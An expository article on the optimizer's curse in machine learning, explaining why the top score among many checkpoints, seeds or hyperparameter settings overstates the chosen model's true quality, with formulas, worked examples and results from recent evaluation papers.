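# The optimizer's curse in selecting checkpoints and hyperparameters by noisy scores

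## Choosing one trained model from many by its score

The optimizer's curse, which many authors call the winner's curse, is an error in choosing the option with the highest estimated value: that estimate tends to be too high. Each estimate is slightly wrong by chance, and an option is more likely to come first if its error raises its estimate. In machine learning, the options are trained models. Training a language model produces many slightly different versions, often dozens and sometimes hundreds, and developers usually score them and keep the one with the highest score.

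### What a training run leaves behind

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on narrower sets of examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and another at the end, so runs of roughly 250 to 750 steps produced between 10 and 31 checkpoints each. Across 75 runs, the median gap in measured accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. Part of that gap is measurement noise, but it is large enough that developers have reason to care which checkpoint they keep.

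Developers also repeat runs with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds generally end with different weights. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training starts, such as the size of each step. Some are coefficients, which are single tunable multipliers. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for answers that score well, a common coefficient sets the strength of the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model. Another coefficient is used when developers merge models by combining their weights. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) sweeps a merging coefficient from 0.1 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the value that does best on validation data, which are items set aside from training.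 The sweep can produce up to 100 candidates, but it ends early after ten values in a row without improvement.

The developer usually needs a single model from this pool, because users get one version and the next stage of training has to start from one set of weights. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers picked one late checkpoint to start the stage that extends the model to longer texts. They also built 22 merged versions by averaging checkpoints and scored them on the same benchmarks that had guided the first choice, but they kept the single checkpoint. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes the release of an average of the last six checkpoints. Averaging avoids the choice among those six, but the developers still have to decide how many checkpoints to include and how much each one counts.

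### Who or what gives the score

An evaluator is whatever produces the score. The simplest is a benchmark with known answers. Qualities such as helpfulness have no answer key, and people need a long time to check each response, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences and use its predictions instead. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the reward model as an easier-to-measure stand-in for the real objective. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the judge may either compare two models' answers, which yields a win rate, or grade each answer alone against a rubric or key, which yields an accuracy. Human raters are evaluators too, and OpenAI acknowledges that even their preferences can miss what a developer cares about.

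Sometimes the evaluator used to choose a checkpoint also supplied the reward during training. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning, using an LLM judge to reward correct answers. They saved a checkpoint after every training step, up to a maximum of just under a hundred. They then had the same judge grade each checkpoint on about 600 fresh questions and kept the one with the highest score. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ranked checkpoints by the rewards the model earned on the hardest training examples just before each save, without using fresh questions.

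In a smaller version of the first procedure, a developer has 20 checkpoints of one model. An LLM judge grades each checkpoint's responses to the same 200 prompts as pass or fail, and the average pass rate is about 75%. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest pass rate.

### What a score is made of

For candidate k, the score splits into three parts:

Sₖ = qₖ + bₖ + eₖ

Here qₖ is true quality, the average performance that the developer cares about over all future uses. Nobody observes it directly. The noise eₖ is random error that averages out with more prompts or repeated runs. The evaluator bias bₖ is error that remains even with more prompts, because the evaluator rewards the wrong thing.

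Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise further. Data noise comes from having drawn these 200 prompts and not another 200 equally good ones. Prediction noise comes from the model itself, which may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. For pass-or-fail grades with one answer per prompt, the standard error of the pass rate covers both:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

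That is about 3 percentage points, or six prompts out of 200. A checkpoint with a true pass rate of 75% will therefore score between 69% and 81% in about 95 of 100 such tests. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Chang and colleagues measured a spread of 3.5 points, so an error of this size could easily reorder the candidates.

Some of the noise in the scores doesn't favor any checkpoint over the others. The 20 checkpoints answer the same prompts, so an unusually hard batch lowers every score. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is typically about equal to the standard error of one model's score. It would be about 1.4 times as large if the two models' errors were independent.

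What counts as noise also depends on what the developer keeps. Wang lists the training seed and the number of training steps among the sources of prediction noise, which is right for comparing training methods. But a developer who keeps a particular checkpoint also keeps the effect of its seed, so that effect is part of the checkpoint's true quality. If the developer uses the scores only to pick a learning rate and then retrains from scratch with a new seed, the original seed's effect is lost and should count as noise.

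Averaging over more conversations does not reduce a judge's bias. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models grade one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, and split the variance of the scores by source. For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, differences in difficulty between conversations contributed a variance of 1.53 to the score on a single conversation, but only 0.02 to the average over all 80. The choice of judge contributed 0.95 to both. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge. These results understate the problem, because Zhu and colleagues measured each judge against the average of the five, so an error that all five share goes undetected and counts as quality.

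With pass-or-fail grades the bias has a simple form. Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses as an illustration. If θ is the true share of right answers, the expected pass rate is

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. At exactly 75% the two kinds of mistake cancel, so a developer who checked only the average of the 20 checkpoints might find nothing wrong with the judge. The judge would still shrink every real difference between checkpoints to six tenths of its size, making those differences harder to distinguish from noise. Such error rates are plausible. The judge in *PRAGREST* agreed with people on 80 of 100 answers that Park and colleagues checked by hand, and the precision and recall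 they report imply nearly the same shrinkage.

A judge like this still preserves the order of the candidates if it makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that these rates may differ. For example, if one checkpoint has picked up a confident style, the judge might pass 40% of its wrong answers but only 30% of the other checkpoints' wrong answers. If that checkpoint is right 73% of the time, its expected score is 76.5%, which is higher than the 75% expected for a checkpoint that is right 75% of the time. Using more prompts would make the worse checkpoint more likely to score higher.

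### Why picking the top score is optimization

Choosing a checkpoint by its score is a way of optimizing against the evaluator, even though it changes no weights, because it uses the evaluator's output to move from a typical candidate to one that the evaluator rates highly. The version researchers have studied most, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from one model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. OpenAI describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a stand-in objective, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it and reinforcement learning as two ways of optimizing against the same reward model. Keeping the best of K checkpoints is the same operation with whole models in place of answers.

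The number of candidates, K, grows quickly because the choices multiply. Saving 20 checkpoints from each of 5 seeds, at each of 4 settings of the KL penalty, produces 400 candidates.

The usual measure of how hard such a choice pushes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the spread of possible outcomes after selection with the spread before it. Its unit, when the logarithms are natural ones, is the nat. OpenAI gives a helpful special case: if a procedure keeps some share of the possible outcomes and discards the rest, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that share. One nat therefore means narrowing the field to about 37% of what was there, and a second nat means narrowing it to 37% again. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that taking the best of K independent draws shifts the outcome by at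 most

log K − (K − 1)/K nats

The limit is about 2 nats for 20 candidates, which is as much narrowing as keeping one possibility in 8. For 400 candidates it is about 5 nats, or keeping one possibility in 150. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats.

Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, had used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues showed with a toy model that it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, no number of draws can shift its output by more than 0.7 nats. The formula can also be too high for checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are similar, so 400 entries in a table are not equivalent to 400 independent draws, and the real shift will usually be smaller than 5 nats. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty affected true reward in much the same way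 as stopping training early, so searching over both penalties and checkpoints may partly duplicate the same search. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their other settings.

Nats are useful for comparing a small search with a large one of the same kind, but much less useful for comparing a search with training. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true performance began to fall, and best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same number. Those nats measure changes in one model's answers, so they don't show that choosing among 400 models, which comes to about half as many nats, is half as risky. Even for one model's answers, Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare different methods of optimization. The count of candidates also leaves out any optimization that happened during training.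 Park and colleagues state that their selection score is the training reward computed on new questions, so every checkpoint after the first had already been optimized to some extent against that judge before selection began.

### Two ways to lose

Suppose the winning checkpoint scores 81% but has a true quality of 76%, and another of the 20 has a true quality of 78%. The developer then publishes a score that is 5 points too high (the overstatement) and gives users a model that is 2 points worse than another it already had (the regret).

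Papers use different names for the first harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measure it against held-out data and call it inflation. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) calls it selection-induced bias, and uses "over-fit in selection" for the failure to pick the best model. This bias can arise without a flawed evaluator. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, make this point about public leaderboards, where sorting models by score puts lucky ones near the top even if each model's score is right on average.

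The winner's score overstates its true quality by its bias plus its noise, b + e. Regret is at most the difference between the winner's total error and that of the truly best candidate. The winner scored at least as high as that candidate, so if it is actually 2 points worse, its error must be at least 2 points higher. Any error the two share cancels out. A judge that is 5 points too generous to everyone adds 5 points to the overstatement but doesn't change which candidate wins. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good, regret is zero whichever one wins, but the winner's score is still likely to be too high.

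An evaluator can therefore be poor at estimating how good a model is but adequate for choosing between models. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, observed that a score being right on average is valuable for the first task but not necessarily important for the second. The choice between models depends on how much the score's errors differ from one candidate to the next.

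## Why the best score overstates the model that earned it

Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the winner's curse in 1971, in auctions for oil and gas leases. Each company based its bid on its estimate of what a tract was worth, so the highest bidder tended to be one that had overvalued it. They argued, in a passage quoted in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975), that a company's estimates could be correct on average across all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the tracts it won. Thaler (1988) separated two meanings of the term. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may earn less profit than it expected.

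The milder meaning, disappointment without a loss, can also apply when there are no rival bidders. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between a decision's actual result and the decision-maker's estimate of it. Smith and Winkler (2006) took up that idea in *The Optimizer's Curse* and gave the effect its current name.

### Candidates that are equally good

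Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased because its error averages zero. But the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

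If three checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, the highest score overstates the true pass rate by about 85% of that standard deviation on average. For example, if all three have a true pass rate of 75% and the standard deviation is 3 points, the highest score will average about 77.5%.

More candidates make the effect larger, because the highest error is low only if all the errors are low. A single error is below one standard deviation about 84% of the time, but 20 independent errors are all below it only about 3% of the time. In general, if F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that the highest of K independent errors is below x is F(x) raised to the power K. The mean of the highest error, written κ here, has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it to any accuracy.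 The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for up to 200 draws and gives a close approximation for larger numbers.

| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum (κ) | √(2 ln K) | Overstatement with 3 points of noise, all candidates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 4.6 points |
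| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 5.6 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 7.5 points |
| 400 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 8.9 points |

The first few candidates produce most of the overstatement. Going from 10 candidates to 20 adds 0.33 to κ, while going from 200 to 400 adds only 0.22.

The third column is a common shortcut that is much too high for small K. It is really an upper bound. Let M be the highest of K standard normal errors, and let t be any positive number. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t × the average of M) is at most the average of exp(tM). That in turn is at most the average of the sum of exp(t × error) over all K errors, which equals K exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives

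average of M ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). Both steps are inequalities, and both are loose when there are few candidates. The bound √(2 ln K) exceeds the exact value by 62% for 4 candidates, 31% for 20 and 17% for 400. Hu and Tang therefore use the exact values.

For equally good candidates, the overstatement is κ times the noise, so more prompts reduce both at the same slow rate. Xu and colleagues derive a rule from this for choosing the size of a benchmark with tied leaders. By the same rule, a developer comparing 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a 75% pass rate and independent noise, would need about 6,500 prompts to reduce the overstatement to 1 percentage point.

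### Candidates that really differ

Candidates usually differ in quality, and the winner's score is still too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let S be a candidate's score and q its true quality, and compare the winner with the candidate that is truly best:

S(winner) − q(winner) ≥ S(winner) − q(best) ≥ S(best) − q(best)

The first inequality holds because the best candidate is at least as good as the winner. The second holds because the winner scored at least as high as the best candidate. The right-hand side is the noise in one fixed candidate's score. That noise averages zero, so the average overstatement on the left can't be negative. The proof only requires each score to be right on average, so the noise doesn't have to be normal, independent or equal across candidates.

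The middle term also splits the overstatement into two parts: the winning score minus the true quality of the best candidate, and the regret, q(best) − q(winner). With an unbiased evaluator, neither part is negative on average, so the expected regret is never larger than the expected overstatement.

In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that for K models sharing a validation set, with a given pattern of noise, the gap between the winning score and the best model's true quality is largest when all the models are equally good. The amount by which the winning score overstates the winner's own quality has the same upper bound, because the noise in the winner's score can't exceed the largest noise in any candidate's score. The values in the table are therefore the worst case for independent normal noise of a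 given size.

Smith and Winkler measured how quickly the problem shrinks as options move apart. They gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the noise at one. The figures first published for this example were too low because of an error in the simulation, and the two authors replaced them in a correction (2007):

| Separation (Δ) | Expected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
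|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option almost three times in four, but the overstatement is still nearly two thirds of what it is when the options are equal. The original paper reported less than half the correct overstatement, and some later material, including Ben-Haim's notes, repeats the old column of figures. Those figures are close to the gap between the winning score and the best option's true value, which suggests that the simulation left out the regret, the difference in true value between the best option and the chosen one.

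The overstatement on a public leaderboard can be far below the ceiling. Xu and colleagues examined a snapshot of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. It listed 173 models, and the two tied for first place scored 79.2%, with noise of about 1.8 points each. If all the models had been equally good and their noise independent, the expected overstatement would have been almost 5 points. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.9 points, because most of the models were too weak to compete for first place and all of them attempted the same tasks. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

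### How much of the winner's lead is real

A developer doesn't know the true values in advance, so it helps to describe the candidates by how much they vary. Suppose their true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise in each score is independent with standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), which is larger than s because the noise spreads them out. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

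lead = κ × √(s² + e²)

Part of that lead reflects better quality and the rest is luck. The real fraction is the reliability of the scores, written h²:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Reliability, h², is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. It is also the slope of the line that best predicts a candidate's true quality from its score. If scores are 10% reliable, candidates that score 5 points above average are on average 0.5 points better than average. The same rule applies to the winner, because under these assumptions the other candidates' scores add no information about the winner's quality. On average, the winner's score therefore overstates its quality by 1 − h² times its lead over the average score.

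Hu and Tang derive this result for systems that rewrite their own instructions, and note that it matches the breeder's equation from genetics. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average, but by only a fraction of the parents' advantage. The rule also applies to the lowest scores, which tend to be too low.

For the 20 checkpoints scored on 200 prompts, the noise is about 3 points. Suppose the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1 point around their average of 75%. Then

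lead = 1.87 × √(1 + 9) ≈ 5.9 points

h² = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

Only about 0.6 points of the winner's lead reflect a higher true pass rate. On average, the winner scores 80.9% but has a true pass rate of 75.6%, so its score is 5.3 points too high. Among the 20 candidates, the one with the highest true pass rate has an expected rate of 76.9%, so the developer also loses about 1.3 points by not always selecting it.

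With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, the noise falls to 0.97 points and the reliability rises to about 0.52. The expected lead is then 2.6 points, of which 1.3 are real. A developer who judged the two procedures by their winning scores would prefer the worse one, because the winning score falls from 80.9% to 77.6% even though the selected model is better, with an expected true pass rate of 76.3%.

Adding candidates increases the overstatement. With 400 checkpoints scored on 200 prompts each, the expected lead rises to 9.4 points, but only 0.9 points of it reflect better quality. Compared with choosing from the original 20 checkpoints, the developer gains about a third of a point in quality but reports a score 3.5 points higher.

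All these figures assume independent noise. If the checkpoints share some noise because they answer the same prompts, both the lead and the overstatement would be smaller. The value of s is also an assumption, and is hard to check from a single table of scores. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If their true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, that figure would be about 3.2, and 20 scores are far too few to tell these cases apart.

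Hu and Tang tested the reliability formula on instructions that Qwen language models had rewritten for themselves, usually four versions at a time. The models answered 600 held-out questions with each version. Hu and Tang then repeatedly split those questions into a small set to choose the best version and a separate set to measure its true lead. With 16 questions for choosing, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of this percentage was off by 6.4 percentage points on average.

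That is good agreement, but Hu and Tang estimated the spread in quality from the same runs, so the test shows that the formula fits and doesn't show that a developer could have predicted the result. The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such rewrites increase s, and so the calculated reliability, without making it easier to choose among the good ones.

### When selection helps and when it hurts

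None of this means that choosing the top score is a bad decision. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and not in the choice. The formula supports him. The expected real gain from selection is

κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

The amount by which the best score overstates the model's true performance is never negative on average, and it grows with the number of candidates. Even with very noisy scores, the winner is on average at least as good as a candidate picked at random.

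The argument assumes that the noise is about the same size for every candidate and independent of quality. A higher score then always means a higher expected quality, so no other way of using the scores would do better on average than picking the highest. When checkpoints answer the same 200 prompts, the noise is nearly equal, at about 3.1 points for a checkpoint that passes 75% of them and 3.2 points for one that passes 70%.

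If some scores are much noisier than others, the top score can be a poor choice. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest of those nine labels was 60, so anyone who chose by label would have got 45 coins instead of 50. At least one of the nine labels will be above 50 in about 94% of draws.

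The nine extra boxes are worse, but extra candidates can lower the expected quality of the pick even if they are as good as the rest. Suppose the developer has scored 20 checkpoints on 2,000 prompts each, and the winner's expected true pass rate is 76.3%. The developer then adds 20 checkpoints from another seed and, to save money, scores them on only 50 prompts each. Their true pass rates have the same average and spread as the first group's, and their scores are unbiased, but the noise in those scores is 6.1 points.

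The best score in the new group will be about 11.6 points above average, but because the reliability is under 3%, only 0.3 points of that lead reflect a higher true pass rate. That checkpoint scores 86.6% on average, against 77.6% for the best of the first group, so the overall winner comes from the new group more than 99% of the time. The winner's expected true pass rate is 75.3%. By doubling the number of candidates, the developer has made the chosen model about 1 point worse. Adding just one checkpoint scored on 50 prompts would make the chosen model about 0.4 points worse.

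A developer who knew s and e could avoid this loss by moving each score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability before ranking the candidates. Without that step, the same mistake can occur whenever a developer compares a new winner with a model whose quality is well known. Suppose the current model has a true pass rate of 77%, measured accurately over months of use. The best of 20 new checkpoints scores 80.9% on 200 prompts, so it looks like an improvement of almost 4 points. Its expected true pass rate is 75.6%, so switching to it would lower the pass rate by 1.4 points on average.

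## Measured gains from picking checkpoints, seeds and hyperparameters

Researchers have found that keeping the top-scoring checkpoint, random seed or hyperparameter setting usually produced a real gain of a fraction of a percentage point, although some kinds of training produce models that differ a lot.

### Where the noise comes from

An LLM judge may grade the same answer differently the second time, which adds to the noise from the choice of prompts and the variation in a model's own answers. Unlike a judge's bias, this inconsistency averages out over many prompts.

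The remaining noise comes from training. A different seed, or 25 more training steps, changes which prompts the model gets right. Part of that change may be a real difference in quality, and the rest would average out over a large enough test, but a single score on 200 prompts isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Errors that all the candidates share

Because the checkpoints answer the same prompts, the noise in candidate k's score is a shared part, c, plus a private part, uₖ. With an unbiased evaluator, the winning score is

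max(qₖ + c + uₖ) = c + max(qₖ + uₖ)

The noise shared by all checkpoints raises or lowers the winning score but doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. It averages zero over many batches of prompts, so the expected overstatement comes only from each checkpoint's private noise.

A developer can estimate the private part of the noise by counting the prompts on which two checkpoints get different grades. If two checkpoints each pass 75% of 200 prompts and their noise is independent, they should disagree on about 75 prompts. If they disagree on about 38, they share half of the noise variance. Wang's comparisons of pairs of models also imply that half is shared. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run probably share more.

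The earlier calculation for 20 checkpoints assumed independent noise of 3 points. If the checkpoints share half of that variance, the private noise is 3/√2, or about 2.1 points. The true pass rates still have a standard deviation of 1 point:

| | Independent noise | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Private noise | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Winner's lead over the average score | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |
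| Share of that lead that is real | 10% | 18% |
| Winner's real lead | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Expected overstatement | 5.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Expected regret | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |

Sharing makes the choice slightly better and the winner's score much less inflated. But any score the developer publishes still contains the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. An easy batch of prompts could therefore push the overstatement well above 5 points, and a hard batch could offset more than half of it.

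In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the overstatement in AutoML, software that tries many models and settings on a dataset and returns the best. Their own program, Orcetra, had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. They reran it with separate validation data to choose the model, and also recorded the score that the old rule would have reported.

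Across 58 classification datasets, the best test score among the first two candidates was on average 0.11 points higher than the test score of the candidate chosen by validation score. With 80 candidates, the gap was 0.27 points. The usual shortcut, which multiplies the noise in one model's score by √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gave 1.30 points.

Zhang and Zhao attribute most of this difference to the shared test data, but some of it has other causes. They assumed 40 candidates for the shortcut, while the median search in the rerun tried only 16. Using the exact expected maximum for 16 candidates reduces the shortcut's estimate from 1.30 points to about 0.85. Shared error alone could explain the rest only if it made up about 90% of the noise variance. Real differences between the candidates probably account for some of it, because the shortcut assumes they are all equally good. The shortcut's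 estimate is also relative to the average candidate, while the 0.27 points are relative to one already picked using the validation data.

The gap averaged 0.27 points but varied widely across datasets. On two thirds of them, the candidate chosen on validation data also had the best test score, so the gap was zero. The largest gap was 3.25 points. Small gaps can also matter when competitors are close. On 104 datasets, choosing candidates on validation data instead of test data reduced the share of datasets that Orcetra won against two established programs from 37.5% to 32.7%.

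Orcetra had originally won on 59.4% of the datasets that were later rerun. Its win rate on them fell to 34.3% after Zhang and Zhao corrected the selection rule and the time limits, which Orcetra had often exceeded. They conclude that the extra computing time contributed more to the false lead than choosing on the test data did.

### Checkpoints from fine-tuning

The median gap of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints suggests that choosing well could make a noticeable difference. To test how much of that gap a developer can gain, Chang and colleagues chose a checkpoint from each run by its accuracy on validation questions, then compared it with the run's last checkpoint on separate test questions.

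The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the training was on mathematics problems. Chang and colleagues later repeated the test with new training runs on common-sense questions, and with a larger validation set for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Questions | Runs | Increase in validation questions | Gain from the increase | Final gain over the last checkpoint |
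|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 32 to about 310 | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Common sense | 12 | 32 to 1,024 | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| GSM8K, larger set | 12 | 32 to 1,024 | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

More validation questions led to better choices in all three tests, but Chang and colleagues could not show in any of them that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one. On the mathematics problems, checkpoints chosen with 32 questions were on average 0.31 points worse than the last checkpoint, although the interval for that difference also included zero. Checkpoints chosen with about 310 questions matched it on average, so the extra questions seem to have mainly prevented a loss rather than produced a gain.

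This is compatible with the earlier result that the top-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as one picked at random, because the last checkpoint isn't a random pick. It has had the most training, which is usually a reason to expect it to be good. A developer who replaces it because of a small difference on 32 questions ignores that information.

Selection may still help, since the interval for mathematics allows for an average gain or loss of about a third of a point. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy did better than using the last one in 9 of the 19 combinations of model and training method, and worse in the other 10.

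To see how misleading the selection scores were, Chang and colleagues split the test questions for all 75 of their original runs into halves. They chose each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of its apparent advantage was luck.

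Noise could also produce much of the original 3.5-point gap. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and they share half of their noise variance. On the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the highest score would still be about 2.6 points above the lowest on average. Checkpoints from one run may share more of their noise, which would make the expected gap smaller.

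Developers often choose checkpoints by validation loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the reference answers. It takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers. In the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint (interval 0.22 to 1.32).

On the mathematics problems, more validation data barely reduced the average shortfall, which was 0.75 points with 32 examples and 0.70 with about 310. This remaining error is evaluator bias, and it probably arises because predicting the wording of a reference solution is a different skill from reaching the right answer. The shortfall was similar on the common-sense questions, at 0.96 points. In the larger GSM8K test it was only 0.10 points, with an interval too wide to rule out a gain.

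Chang and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't need correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among a run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that agrees with those answers most often. In the split-half test, the rule's apparent gain was 0.31 points larger on the questions used for choosing than on the other half, compared with 1.29 points when choosing by accuracy. On the mathematics problems, its gain over the last checkpoint was 0.15 points, again too small to distinguish from zero.

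### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Scores can fluctuate more during reinforcement learning, and researchers often report the highest point of a run. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares four training methods on three models, separately for mathematics and programming, for a total of 24 training runs. Its main results use the checkpoint from each run with the best average score over three sets of problems. An appendix also gives results for the checkpoint at a fixed point in training and for the best checkpoint on each set of problems. Under the second rule, one row of results may come from three different checkpoints.

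Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint separately for each evaluation set apparently raised average scores by 1.98 points for the two standard methods and 1.71 points for the two new ones, compared with using the checkpoint at the fixed point in training. Choosing one checkpoint per run gained about half a point less, or roughly 1.3 points.

These gains were measured on the same problems used to choose the checkpoint, so they are comparable to the 1.33 points in the split-half test of fine-tuning. Some of the gain may be real, because reinforcement learning can make a model worse if it continues for too long, but finding out how much would require a separate set of problems.

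Choosing the peak helped the standard methods slightly more, so it can't explain why the new methods generally came out ahead in mathematics. But it did affect some of the smaller differences. On the OLMo-3-7B model, the two new methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% in mathematics at their peaks, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed point.

Nguyen and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tried to find better checkpoints without a validation set. They scored each checkpoint by the average reward on the few percent of questions on which the model was least certain, drawn from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint was saved. They measured uncertainty by how improbable the words of an answer were under the model's own predictions, averaged over the length of the answer. The training program already records these numbers,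 so this method adds almost no computation.

They tested it on three models with about one billion parameters or fewer, using three sets of training questions and four mathematics benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations, the rule gave the best result, or came close enough to count as a tie, in 20. Averaging the published results over the nine pairs of model and training set gives the rule's gain over the last checkpoint:

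| Benchmark | Average gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5 points |
| Minerva Math | 0.0 points |
| OlympiadBench | 0.4 points |
| AMC 2023 | 2.8 points |

The gain on MATH-500 is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues used that benchmark to decide what percentage of questions counted as most uncertain. They tried values from 1% to 20% and kept the one with the highest accuracy, so the final MATH-500 score is the best of several noisy scores. The gain on AMC 2023 doesn't have this problem, but the benchmark has at most 50 questions, so one question is worth at least 2 points. On the other two benchmarks, the rule did about as well as keeping the last checkpoint.

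### Whether a lucky seed is a better model

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with the same settings and different seeds, which would be far too expensive for large language models. The networks sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, into ten categories. Their average accuracy on its 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds reached more than 95%.

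He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the single best network was no better than average. A developer who trained many networks and kept the most accurate one would have gained almost nothing.

The reason is that, after full training, the networks' mistakes were close to independent from one image to the next. One test image, for example, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, about 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. A network's score is then like the number of heads from 10,000 coins, each with its own odds. If εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong and n is the number of images, the variance in accuracy from luck alone is

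(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences between networks. Jordan proved that subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance, then multiplying by n/(n − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. For these networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points.

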